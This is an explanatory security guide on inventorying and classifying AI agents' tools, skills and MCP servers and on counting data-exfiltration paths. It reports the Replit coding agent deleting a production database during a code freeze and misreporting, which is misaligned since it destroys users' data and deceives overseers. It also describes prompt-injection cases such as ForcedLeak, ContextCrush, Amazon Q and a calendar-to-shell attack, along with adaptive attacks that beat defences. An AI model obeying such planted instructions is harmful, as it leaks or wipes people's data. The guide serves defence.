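The record has ten fields, some of which are harder to fill in than they look: agent, extension, version, publisher, tool, credential and scope, data reached, effect, owner, and last use.

The list should give the version that is running and the date someone checked it. A server configured to use the "latest" version fetches new releases as they appear, so "latest" is useless as an entry. For a remote server, there may be no version to verify. Ox Security, another vendor, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that 67% of the MCP servers ran on infrastructure their publishers controlled, so outsiders couldn't check what code they were running. For these servers, the list has to give the address and the date of the last check instead.

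Server addresses can also stop working. In a separate study of 15,465 servers in three public registries, Ox found that over 2% of the 5,095 hostnames no longer led anywhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that some of these names were for sale, so an attacker could buy one and impersonate the old server. The study covered servers available to install, not ones a company had installed, but its findings are a good reason to check that every address on the list still works.

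The correct entry in the publisher field is sometimes "unknown". Ox could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages.

The credential field should record whose account the tool uses, what the credential permits, where the organisation stores it and when it expires, but never the secret itself. Noma suggests asking whether the agent uses a shared identity or the individual user's, and whether the permissions fit the task or come from a wider role. The answers determine the next field, "data reached", which covers everything the tool can access with that credential, even if people have only used it for one folder.

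"Effect" describes plainly what a call does, so the organisation can later sort its tools into read-only and write-capable. "Owner" is a person inside the organisation who can say whether the tool is still needed. "Last use" comes from the logs and should be recorded for each tool rather than each connector, since people may use one of a connector's tools every day and another never.

An instruction-only skill would drop out of a list built this way, so it needs a row of its own.

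### An example with nine tools

In this invented example, an online shop has an agent that helps its support staff answer customers. The agent has nine tools and no shell. One of the tools, `read_reviews`, comes in a plugin that also contains an instruction-only skill for writing reports. The table omits the agent field because it is "support agent" in every record.

| Tool | Extension, version and publisher | Credential and scope | Data reached | Effect | Owner | Last use |
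| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `search_customers` | Customer server 2.3, the shop's IT team | Shared service account; read and edit all customers | Names, addresses, orders | Returns matching customers | Head of support | 6 Oct |
| `update_customer` | Customer server 2.3, the shop's IT team | The same account | The same records | Changes a customer's record | Head of support | 6 Oct |
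| `read_ticket` | Helpdesk connector, remote, helpdesk company | Each user's helpdesk login; read and reply | Customers' messages and attachments | Returns a ticket | Head of support | 6 Oct |
| `reply_to_ticket` | Helpdesk connector, remote, helpdesk company | The same login | The same tickets | Sends a reply to the customer | Head of support | 6 Oct |
| `search_files` | Storage connector, remote, storage company | Head of support's account; read, edit and delete | The whole company drive | Returns matching files | IT manager | 2 Oct |
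| `delete_file` | Storage connector, remote, storage company | The same account | The same drive | Deletes a file | IT manager | No calls in 90 days |
| `read_inbox` | Email connector, remote, email company | Support mailbox; read and send | All email to the support address | Returns messages | IT manager | 6 Oct |
| `send_email` | Email connector, remote, email company | The same mailbox | The same mailbox | Sends an email to any address | IT manager | 5 Oct |
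| `read_reviews` | Reviews plugin 1.4, independent developer | API key; read only | Public reviews of the shop | Returns reviews | Marketing manager | 1 Oct |
| None (reporting skill) | Reviews plugin 1.4, independent developer | None of its own | Anything the nine tools reach | Tells the agent how to write reports | Marketing manager | 1 Oct |

In this example, configuration files would have shown only three of the nine tools: the two from the customer server and `read_reviews`. The other six come from connectors that an administrator switched on in the AI product's console.

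The storage company's record of grants shows, as the files and console did not, that the head of support linked the drive with their own account. That account can open the entire company drive, so anyone who uses the support agent can search files meant only for senior staff. The logs show that nobody has called `delete_file` in 90 days, so the shop could block it without disrupting anyone's work. But `search_files` would still use a credential that permits deletion. To fix that, the shop would have to replace the credential with one that can only read the support team's folder.

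## Sorting tools into read-only and write-capable

A read-only tool returns information without changing the system it reads, while a write-capable tool can create, change, delete, send or execute something. Most tools take a few seconds to sort if an inventory describes what each call does. For example, `search_files` is read-only and `delete_file` is write-capable. An organisation can then let the agent use read-only tools fairly freely and keep its approvals and tightest limits for calls that change something.

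Some tools can both read and write. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a proposal by GitHub's Sam Morrow to change MCP, gives the example of `manage_files`, which reads or deletes a file depending on the action the model requests. A database tool that accepts any query can also do both, because the model writes the query. These tools belong with the write-capable ones, even if nobody has used them to delete anything yet.

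### How a read can do harm

A tool that fetches web pages can send data out, even though it looks read-only because fetching a page doesn't normally change the website. Every request includes the page's address, which can contain other text, such as a customer's phone number. Whoever runs the website can then find the number in its log. In a case known as ForcedLeak, Salesforce's Agentforce agent looked up sensitive records and sent them out in the address of an image, according to Help Net Security's report on Noma's analysis. The address pointed to a domain that Salesforce still had on its list of permitted sites. If Salesforce had removed the domain, the data could not have left by that route.

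A search query also discloses its text to the search company. If a lawyer's agent searches the web for a client's name together with "insolvency", the company learns something the client may not have told its bank, even if no attacker is involved. The Model Context Protocol specification advises applications to show users a tool's inputs before calling it, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration".

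The data a read returns can also cause problems. A search of a shared drive may turn up a file of passwords. The search doesn't change the drive, but it puts the passwords in the conversation, where the model can use them in later calls, and possibly in the logs. The result may also contain hostile instructions. In the ContextCrush case, also from Noma's analysis, a developer asked the coding agent Cursor for help, and it fetched documentation that an attacker had poisoned. The agent then copied local files into a GitHub issue that the attacker controlled. The fetch only read data, and the files left through a different tool. A rule limiting where the agent could post would have prevented the leak.

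Reads can also have small side effects. Opening an email may mark it as read, which can lead a colleague to overlook it, and a badly written query can slow a database for everyone. Marking an email as read is too minor a change to make an inbox reader write-capable, but the tool's owner should know about it.

"Read-only" therefore describes whether a tool changes the system, not where the information goes. It helps if the inventory also records who receives each tool's inputs and who can write the text it returns. For an internal price list, both are probably the organisation's own staff, while for a web search both are strangers. These records will also help to find read-only tools that are dangerous in combination.

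### Four kinds of write-capable tool

"Write-capable" covers everything from renaming a document to wiping a server, so it needs finer classes.

A reversible change is one that somebody can undo, such as an edit to a document with a version history. Whether a change is reversible depends more on the system than on the tool, and also on the number of changes. One wrong address in a customer database is easy to correct, but if an agent enters four thousand over a weekend while customers are making genuine changes, the errors may take weeks to sort out.

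A destructive change removes or overwrites something that can't be reliably recovered. Backups help, but restoring last night's backup loses today's work. If nobody has tested restoring a system from its backup, it's safer to treat changes to that system as destructive.

Sending outward covers emails, public posts, orders and payments. These actions may leave the organisation's own records intact, but someone else now has the message or the money. If an email goes to the wrong person, the sender can apologise but can't take back what that person has read.

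The fourth class is running code. A shell can do everything in the other three classes, and its name doesn't show which of them a call will involve. The limits come from the account and machine that run the code.

Noma checked hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for eight risky capabilities, and according to Help Net Security the most common was the ability to change state or data. People mostly install extensions to get work done, so a first inventory will probably contain many write-capable tools. Sorting these by whether their changes can be reversed shows where to start.

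### The four MCP hints

Developers of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can label their own tools with tool annotations, which have been part of the protocol since its March 2025 revision. Apart from a display title, the annotations are four yes-or-no hints. The table combines their definitions in the MCP schema with the uses that a March 2026 post on the MCP blog suggests for clients (MCP's word for the software on the agent's side).

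| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation prompt if the hint is true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; when false, it only adds things | True | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False | Retry a failed call if the hint is true |
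| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True | Check the result for untrusted content |

If a tool's author sets no hints, a client should assume that the tool writes, may make destructive changes, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` only matter for tools that write. `idempotentHint` is useful when a connection drops and the client doesn't know whether a call went through. It can safely repeat a call that sets an address to "12 Mill Lane", but repeating a call that pays an invoice could pay it twice.

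The hints don't match the four classes above. An email adds a message and deletes nothing, so an honest author could set `destructiveHint` to false for `send_email`. A client that warned users only about destructive tools would send the email without a warning. Conversely, an edit that overwrites a paragraph is destructive in MCP's sense even if one click restores the old text. MCP also has no hint for running code.

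`openWorldHint` doesn't reliably identify tools that send information outward, because tool authors can reasonably disagree about what "external" means. It could mean anything beyond the company's network or anything beyond the local machine. StackOne, a vendor that connects agents to business software, sets the hint to true for all its actions because they call other companies' services, so looking up a colleague's job title and emailing a stranger get the same value. An organisation that wants to use the four classes will have to record them itself.

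Many authors don't set the hints. Only one of the 18 tools in the project's own example server had annotations until May 2026, when the maintainers merged *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026), which labelled the rest. Clients have also been slow to use the hints. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, in March 2026 no MCP client let users filter tools by their hints or displayed the hints in its approval prompts. Clients most often used them to decide whether to prompt at all.

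### Why a hint from an untrusted server proves nothing

The server's author sets each hint, and the protocol doesn't check it against the tool's code. An author who wants a tool to delete files without a prompt can set `readOnlyHint` to true. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

A warning from an unknown server that a tool is dangerous doesn't change what a careful client does, because the client already treats that server's tools as dangerous. The warning is still more believable than a claim that the tool is safe, since a dishonest author gains nothing by making a tool look more dangerous than it is.

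The protocol's designers disagreed about whether the hints were worth having. During review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, said the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but he wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. The Model Context Protocol blog describes the result as a compromise in which every annotation became a hint, clients had to distrust hints by default, and each client could decide how much weight to give them based on the information it had about the server.

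Hosmer's rule seems right for strangers' servers. The compromise makes more sense for a company that runs its own servers, where mistakes are more likely than deception and the hints can help a reviewer find the tools that delete things without opening every tool. But the compromise requires the client to decide which servers to trust. According to the same post, most clients trust any server that has been installed, so they may rely on the labels of one that somebody has just installed in a hurry.

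Even a well-meaning author can publish a false hint. ToolUniverse, a tool library from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard, reverses MCP's defaults by labeling every tool read-only and non-destructive unless its author changes the labels. Comments in the code describe this as the default for database queries, where it is usually correct. But if someone adds a tool that writes and forgets to change the labels, the library would label it safe. Under MCP's own defaults, the same oversight leads to an unnecessary prompt for the user.

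### Proposals for richer labels

By April 2026, contributors had proposed several additions to the hints. Two of them bear directly on problems in this section.

SEP-1862 would address tools such as `manage_files`, which can both read and delete. At present the developer has to label such a tool for its worst action, so users get a deletion warning even when the agent is only reading, and people who see many needless warnings stop reading them. Under the proposal, the client would send the server the planned inputs before making a call, and the server would return hints for that call. SamMorrowDrums kept the worst-case hints as a fallback for clients that don't ask. One reviewer liked the idea but pointed out that the reply repeats the tool's input schema, and asked what a client should do if the repeated schema differs from the original. Clients would still have to trust the server, which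 could falsify these hints as easily as static ones.

SEP-1913, written by people at GitHub and OpenAI, would add labels to a tool's results as well as its definition. A server could label a search result as sensitive, private or from outside, and the label would stay with the data in later calls. This would help when a search returns a password file, which no one could predict when labeling the search tool. *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, by kapil8811, describes trial code for the proposal, with labels for health, personal and financial data, for credentials, for where data goes, and for how severe a call's outcome could be.

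Another proposal, SEP-1984, would add a broad set of labels for governance and user interfaces. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, objected that an early draft didn't make clear to him how the labels would change a client's behavior. Asking what a label would change is a good test for any label, including one in a company's own spreadsheet. Three smaller proposals would each add a single hint (`unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`), and a fourth, SEP-2417, concerns model preferences for tools.

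None of the seven proposals has become part of the protocol. The July 2026 release overhauled much of MCP, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the four hints. In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol site's list of accepted and final proposals included none of the seven. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* (April 2026) gives the last recorded status of SEP-1862, SEP-1913, SEP-1984 and SEP-2417 as "draft", meaning that each had a sponsor. The charter set up a group to consider the proposals together, which can make recommendations but not decisions.

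The four hints are unlikely to change quickly. Model Context Protocol (2026), the roadmap as updated on 16 November, plans the next release for 30 March 2027, with reviews closing two and a half months earlier. Its priorities include "primitive annotations", but those label the intended audience and importance of a piece of content and are unrelated to the hints. Proposals outside the priority areas wait longer for review and must meet a higher standard.

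An organisation that runs both the server and the client can already add its own labels to tools, such as one for tools that send things outward. It can put them in the `_meta` field, which MCP tool definitions include for custom data. Other people's clients would ignore these labels.

### Read-only labels and read-only enforcement

A label describes how a tool is supposed to behave but doesn't block writes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers recommend enforcement for anything that needs a guarantee, and the MCP blog notes that a server can set `readOnlyHint` to true "and delete your files anyway". An organisation can enforce read-only access in the database, the token or the server, so that attempted writes fail.

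A database role is an account with a list of permitted operations. If the role permits only reading, the database rejects a deletion regardless of what the model wrote or how the author labelled the tool. The same tool, such as DBHub, can therefore be read-only or write-capable depending on the role it uses, so it makes sense to check a tool's credential before classifying it.

A token scope does the same job for an online service. If the user granted permission only to read a calendar, the calendar service rejects an attempt to add a meeting. The MCP specification also lets a server list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, so the model needn't be given tools it can't use. The service still has to check the token on each call.

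Scopes are only as precise as the service makes them. SamMorrowDrums described wanting people to read public repositories through GitHub's own MCP server without granting the scope that private ones need. The same tool reads both, so with one scope for each tool he had to request the wider scope from everyone. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting* (2026), this is partly because the protocol has no guidance on how to define and manage scopes for tools, which leaves the work to individual developers. Whoever checks a tool should therefore read the scopes on its token rather than assume they match the tool's name.

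A server mode is a setting in the MCP server that turns off its write tools. GitHub's server has a read-only mode, which about 17% of users had enabled, according to the Model Context Protocol blog in March 2026. The post doesn't explain how users were counted. Some of the other 83% need to write, and others may rely on tokens with narrow permissions. Still, the figure suggests that most people don't turn such a mode on. A mode is also weaker than a role or a scope because it depends on the server's code being correct. If the server's token permits writing and the agent has a shell that can reach the token, the agent could bypass the server.

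An agent with a read-only role can still leak data, for example by reading a customer list and including it in a web address it requests. Preventing this requires limits on network access.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit, a company whose service builds and runs software for its users, deleted a production database, the live one that real users depend on. Help Net Security reports that the database held more than 1,200 executive records and that the agent deleted it during a code freeze, when a team agrees not to change its software. Noma lists the case among those that need no attacker. No poisoned document or malicious plugin was involved, so checking documents and plugins would not have prevented the deletion.

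A code freeze is an agreement, so it works on people who remember it and choose to comply. The deletion went through, so the credential the agent used must have permitted it. If the agent's only credential for the production database had been read-only, the database would have rejected the command with an error. The agent could still have had full write access to a separate development copy, where a mistake would do much less damage.

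That credential would not have improved the model's judgement. The agent could still have damaged the code, given its user a false report, and read all 1,200 records. Outside a freeze, the credential would also have been a nuisance, because releases sometimes require changes to the live database and someone would have had to grant write access for them. But nobody should be changing production during a freeze, so removing write access for those days would have caused the team almost no inconvenience.

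### The nine example tools, sorted

The online shop's support agent has five read-only tools and four write-capable ones. None of them runs code. The last column shows what the shop's inventory recorded about each credential.

| Tool | Class | Writing that its credential permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `search_customers` | Read-only | Editing any customer's record |
| `read_ticket` | Read-only | Replying to customers |
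| `search_files` | Read-only | Editing and deleting files |
| `read_inbox` | Read-only | Sending email |
| `read_reviews` | Read-only | None |
| `update_customer` | Write-capable: reversible change | Editing any customer's record |
| `delete_file` | Write-capable: destructive change | Editing and deleting files |
| `reply_to_ticket` | Write-capable: sending outward | Replying to customers |
| `send_email` | Write-capable: sending outward | Sending email |

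Only `read_reviews` has a credential that limits it to reading. The other four read-only tools share credentials with tools that write, so they are read-only only as long as the servers' code works as intended. That may be good enough for `search_customers`, whose code the shop's own IT team wrote. It's harder to accept for `search_files`, where a bug in a third-party connector could use the shared credential to delete files anywhere on the company drive.

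Two of the entries depend on facts outside the inventory. Listing `update_customer` as reversible assumes that the customer database keeps the old values. If it doesn't, the tool belongs with `delete_file`. If the storage company keeps deleted files for 30 days, a `delete_file` call could be reversed, but only if somebody notices the missing file in that time.

The two tools that send messages outside the shop also differ more than the table shows. `reply_to_ticket` can only reach the customer who opened the ticket, while `send_email` can reach any address. If the shop could require an approval prompt for only one of them, it should be `send_email`.

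## Finding combinations of tools that expose data

A support agent with both `read_inbox` and `send_email` lets anyone who knows the shop's email address put text in front of the model and perhaps get private data back. Classifying tools one at a time can't find this kind of problem, because neither tool is alarming for a support agent to have on its own. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say that a tool called `search_emails` is neither safe nor dangerous by itself, because its risk depends on the other tools in the session.

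### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Untrusted content includes any attacker-controlled text or images that could reach the model. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails because the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the model or no way to receive the data.

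People easily overlook the ways data can leave an agent. Willison calls them almost limitless, since any tool that makes a web request can send data out, including one that loads an image. Even a link can carry data out if the user clicks it.

A single extension can supply all three capabilities. Willison describes a case in which GitHub's MCP server could read public issues (reports that anyone can file), read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that exposed the private data. An organisation that checked only for dangerous pairs of extensions would have missed this risk.

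By June 2025 Willison had collected dozens of examples of such attacks, against products including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which the data left. A vendor can do that in its own product, but when a user combines tools from several makers, no single maker controls the whole session. Willison therefore advises users to avoid the combination. The online shop would find this advice hard to follow, because its support agent has to read customers' messages, look up their orders and reply to them.

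### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, turns the trifecta into a rule for people who design agents. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

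If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check. The limit of two comes partly from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes its 2019 guideline that programmers should pick no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

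Meta illustrates its rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. A spam message contains instructions for the bot to collect the private contents of the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer could remove A by letting the bot read only emails from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. To remove C, the developer could limit new emails to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. A developer can therefore satisfy the rule by narrowing a tool, whereas Willison advises users to drop one of the three capabilities.

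An agent can also move from one pair to another during a session. For example, it might research a topic on the web with no access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because any hostile text from the web is still in the model's context.

Meta's rule covers more than the trifecta because its property C includes changing things. For example, an email that tricks an agent into deleting files falls outside the trifecta, since no data leaves, but the agent's action still counts under C. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this addition but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at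 Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the rule then depends on someone correctly deciding which systems are sensitive. They may overlook a shared calendar, for example, even though an agent with access to it could cancel everyone's meetings.

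### Damage that needs no data to leave

Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026) summarises a report by the vendor Noma Security and argues that real incidents have already broken the Rule of Two. In July 2025 a hacker used a pull request to add a prompt to the VS Code editor extension for Amazon Q, a coding agent. The prompt told the agent to wipe the user's files and delete resources in Amazon's cloud. The article's other case, the Replit deletion, involved no attacker.

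Both cases fall outside the trifecta, which covers only data theft. They are weaker evidence against Meta's rule. Replit's agent had B and C, a pair that Meta allows to run with little human involvement, as in its example of an internal coding agent that changes production systems. But Meta also warns that following the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, so the deletion shows the risk of treating the rule as sufficient.

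The rule works less well in the Amazon Q case. The hostile prompt arrived inside the extension, which users had reason to trust, so an organisation applying the rule would probably have recorded that the agent received no untrustworthy input, and nobody would have noticed the mistake.

Noma prefers to ask how much damage an agent could do when something goes wrong. Asking this would have revealed the Replit problem, because the agent could damage the production database. It is less useful for finding where untrusted text can enter a session, which the trifecta explicitly covers.

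### Counting the paths

An organisation can look for the trifecta by giving each tool in its inventory up to three marks:

- **P** if the tool reads private data.
- **U** if it reads untrusted content.
- **S** if it can send data out.

A path consists of one tool for each mark, and the same tool can serve for more than one mark. The number of paths is P × U × S, where P, U and S are the numbers of tools with each mark.

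The shop's agent has four P tools (`search_customers`, `search_files`, `read_ticket` and `read_inbox`), three U tools (`read_ticket`, `read_inbox` and `read_reviews`) and two S tools (`reply_to_ticket` and `send_email`). That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 paths. On one path, an attacker posts a review containing instructions. The agent reads the review while preparing a report, looks up customers' addresses, and emails them to the attacker. Each call is a valid use of its tool. On four of the 24 paths, one tool supplies both the private data and the hostile text, as when `read_inbox` returns an attacker's message alongside confidential ones.

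Suppose the shop adds `fetch_url`, a tool that retrieves web pages. Its author can correctly label it read-only, but it needs a U because strangers write web pages, and an S because the requested address can carry data. The shop could avoid the S by blocking addresses that the model composes itself, as Meta suggests for a travel assistant. Otherwise the number of paths doubles, and a reviewer who looked only at tools that can write would have approved the change.

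A shell needs all three marks. It can open private files, download text and send data anywhere the network allows.

| Tools in the session | P | U | S | Paths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original nine | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| The nine and `fetch_url` | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |
| The nine and a shell | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |
| The nine, `fetch_url` and a shell | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |

These numbers count possible paths and don't measure the probability of an attack, so a session with 60 paths isn't two and a half times as likely to leak data as one with 24. Some paths are also more serious than others. Six of the original 24 get private data through `search_files`, and they can expose anything on the company drive because the shop connected that tool through the head of support's account. The six that get it through `read_ticket` can expose only customers' messages and attachments.

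The count is most useful for comparing a session before and after a change. If the marks are right, a count of zero means that one part of the trifecta is missing. Removing the most obvious tool, `send_email`, would not bring the shop's count to zero, because 12 paths would remain, all through `reply_to_ticket`.

Two of the nine tools, `update_customer` and `delete_file`, have no marks, so they don't affect the count. The shop can cover damage that doesn't require data to leave by multiplying the number of U tools by the number of write-capable tools, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. One of these pairs could let a hostile ticket get the agent to delete files. The list of write-capable tools is enough to cover mistakes the model makes on its own, since those involve no hostile text.

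The count should cover every tool available in one session, including the agent's built-in tools and those from any server or plugin. Some attacks also span sessions. Help Net Security describes a pattern in Noma's report in which an insider alters an agent's long-term memory so that the agent later makes small, regular transfers of money. If an agent can save notes and read them back, the tool that reads them needs a U whenever someone untrusted could have influenced the notes.

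### Untrusted content in a company's own systems

The U mark is easy to get wrong because it depends on who wrote the text, not on who runs the system. ForcedLeak, a flaw that Noma found in Salesforce's Agentforce, is an example. Salesforce's software for keeping customer records has a Web-to-Lead feature, which lets potential customers submit their details through a form on a company's website. Noma showed that an attacker could put instructions in the form, and Salesforce would store them as an ordinary record. When an employee asked the agent to process the new lead, the agent treated the attacker's text as authoritative.

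In the path count, the customer database supplied both the private data and the untrusted content, and a request for an image carried the data out. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead enabled, and had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Noma reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce then enforced a list of trusted web addresses and secured an expired domain that attackers could have used. This fix blocked the route for sending data out but had to leave the form open, because the form exists so that strangers can write to the company.

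The shop's count of 24 is correct only if staff enter all customer records. If customers type in their own names and delivery notes, `search_customers` must also be marked U, and the count rises to 32. If someone then saves a supplier's document to the company drive, `search_files` must be marked U too, and the count rises to 40. A reviewer can check each tool by asking whether someone outside the company could get text into its results.

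The S mark needs similar care. In the GitHub case, data could leave in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project and not obviously a message. If the shop's customers can see their own records online, `update_customer` would need an S too, because an attacker could have the agent copy private data into the attacker's record.

### What a shell adds to a calendar

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers cite a demonstration that combined a calendar server with a tool for running code on the user's computer. Researchers put hostile instructions in the description of a calendar event. The maintainers consider the code tool the key part of the attack, and they say a shell built into the agent's software is just as dangerous. In their view, MCP adds to the risk by making it very easy for users to combine tools from several servers in this way.

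A read-only calendar tool has a P and a U. If it is the only tool in the session, there is no S, so the number of paths is zero. Adding a shell, which has all three, gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 paths.

LayerX, a browser security vendor, describes a similar demonstration in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* dates the report to 9 February 2026. A user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download and run code, and Claude followed them using an extension that can execute commands. LayerX says the user saw no confirmation prompt.

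LayerX gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and says that it affects 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users, and that Anthropic decided not to fix it. The 10,000 figure is the number of users exposed, not the number attacked, and LayerX doesn't say how many of them had also connected a calendar. The attack needed both the calendar and command extensions, and a request vague enough that the model interpreted it as a request to run code. Showing the user the command before it ran would have given them a chance to refuse, and a sandbox would have limited what the code could reach. Keeping the command extension out of sessions that read the calendar would have prevented the attack.

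An attacker's instructions can also come from text other than a calendar event. In DockerDash, another case Help Net Security cites from Noma's report, an attacker published a software package with instructions hidden in its metadata. When Docker's assistant, Gordon, inspected the package, it ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine.

### How common the combination is

Noma's 2026 check of popular MCP servers and skills for eight risky capabilities is the closest thing to a survey, though neither of the two articles about it gives a more exact sample size than "hundreds". Security Boulevard gives these results:

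| Finding | MCP servers | Skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk capabilities (servers) or at least one risky characteristic (skills) | 76% | 62% |
| Ability to change state or data | 60% | 57% |
| Ability to run arbitrary code | About 25% | Not given |

According to Help Net Security's article, half of the MCP servers that could communicate externally also accepted untrusted input and had access to sensitive data. Installing any one of that half supplies the whole trifecta. The articles don't give the number of servers that could communicate externally, so the figure can't be converted to a share of all servers.

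Noma's count is also an imperfect guide to what happens in practice. It covers what servers can do, and a narrow credential may prevent some of that. But it looks at each server separately, so it misses combinations across servers, such as the calendar and the code tool. Since people often connect more than one server, the trifecta may be more common in real sessions than in individual servers.

Skills can also bring in untrusted content. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, scanned skills for the security vendor Snyk, using language models and fixed rules. They found that 17.7% of the skills on the marketplace ClawHub fetched and processed third-party content, such as web pages or social media posts. Nine of the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh, did the same. The researchers say many of these skills are benign by design. An attacker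 can still exploit such a skill without tampering with it, by posting content where the skill will fetch it.

If a skill's script fetches web pages, the skill needs its own marks. An instruction-only skill uses tools already in the count, so it adds no paths, but it can make the agent use a path more often. For example, the shop's reporting skill could include an instruction to read every new review each morning, and an attacker's review would then reach the model within a day.

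### How often injected instructions work

A path is harmless if the model ignores the hostile text. Willison says there is "a very good chance" that a model will follow such text, and he can't be more definite because models don't always respond the same way.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025, has 14 authors, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Willison reports that they repeatedly attacked each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules), changing the attack according to what had worked. In one method, an attacking model interacted with the defended system over 32 sessions of five rounds each and learned from the system's responses.

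The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority. Spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can recognise it as data, let through 28% of fixed attacks and 99% of adaptive ones. PIGuard held up best, letting through 0% of fixed attacks and 71% of adaptive ones. The study also included a competition with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund, in which human attackers defeated every defence.

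These results show how badly defences can fail against a determined attacker, but not how often a model released in 2026 would obey an ordinary planted sentence while using tools. That rate could be far lower. The results also suggest what to ask a vendor that reports a low rate: whether the testers could adapt their attacks, how many attempts they had, and whether the model had real tools to misuse.

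An attacker can send more than one email, so the number of attempts matters. Willison says that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. If each email had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 emails would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With a filter that catches 99%, the chance would be about 18% for 20 emails and 87% for 200. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who sends the same text 200 times may do worse than this, while one who learns from each failure will probably do better.

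## Vetting a skill or plugin before installing it

Vetting lets an organisation reject a harmful skill or plugin before any agent loads it. Starting with the quickest checks saves time, because an extension that fails one doesn't need the rest. A reviewer can look at the publisher first, then the access the extension requests, then every file including the metadata, then the scripts and remote addresses, and finally run the extension somewhere isolated. Suppose the online shop's head of support has found a free marketplace skill that turns a week of tickets into a spreadsheet of complaints.

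### The publisher

A marketplace listing shows whatever name the publisher chose. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced 54.1% of its confirmed malicious skills to a single actor, who used templates to imitate well-known brands. If the listing names a company, the reviewer should reach the skill through a link on that company's own website. If it names an individual, the reviewer can check the account's age and other work. According to Snyk (2026), anyone with a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account could publish on the ClawHub marketplace in February.

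Popularity is weak evidence that a skill is safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw malicious skills with large download counts, which publishers can inflate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found vulnerabilities somewhat less often in skills from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a like), but still found many. Recent updates made no measurable difference to how often vulnerabilities appeared.

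A digital signature is better evidence, but it shows only that the files haven't changed since a particular developer signed them. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) points out that such checks can't evaluate what a skill's text means, so a signed skill can still contain harmful instructions.

### The requested access

The complaints skill needs to read tickets and write one spreadsheet. If it also requests permission to send email or run any shell command, its author should have a reason that the reviewer can check. Such requests can appear in the `allowed-tools` field, the tokens a plugin requires, the permissions of its MCP servers, and the other plugins it depends on.

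Badhe and Tiwari describe skills that request more permissions than their advertised job needs, and others that use more permissions than they declare. A short list of permissions may therefore be incomplete, so the reviewer has to compare it with the files.

Excessive permission requests often result from carelessness, which is why Liu, Wang and colleagues rate them as low severity. The shop could narrow the request and continue the review, as long as the skill still works with the narrower access.

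### Every file, including the metadata

The reviewer should download the files to a folder that no agent uses, without installing them, and open them in a plain text editor. Even asking an agent to look at them could load the skill.

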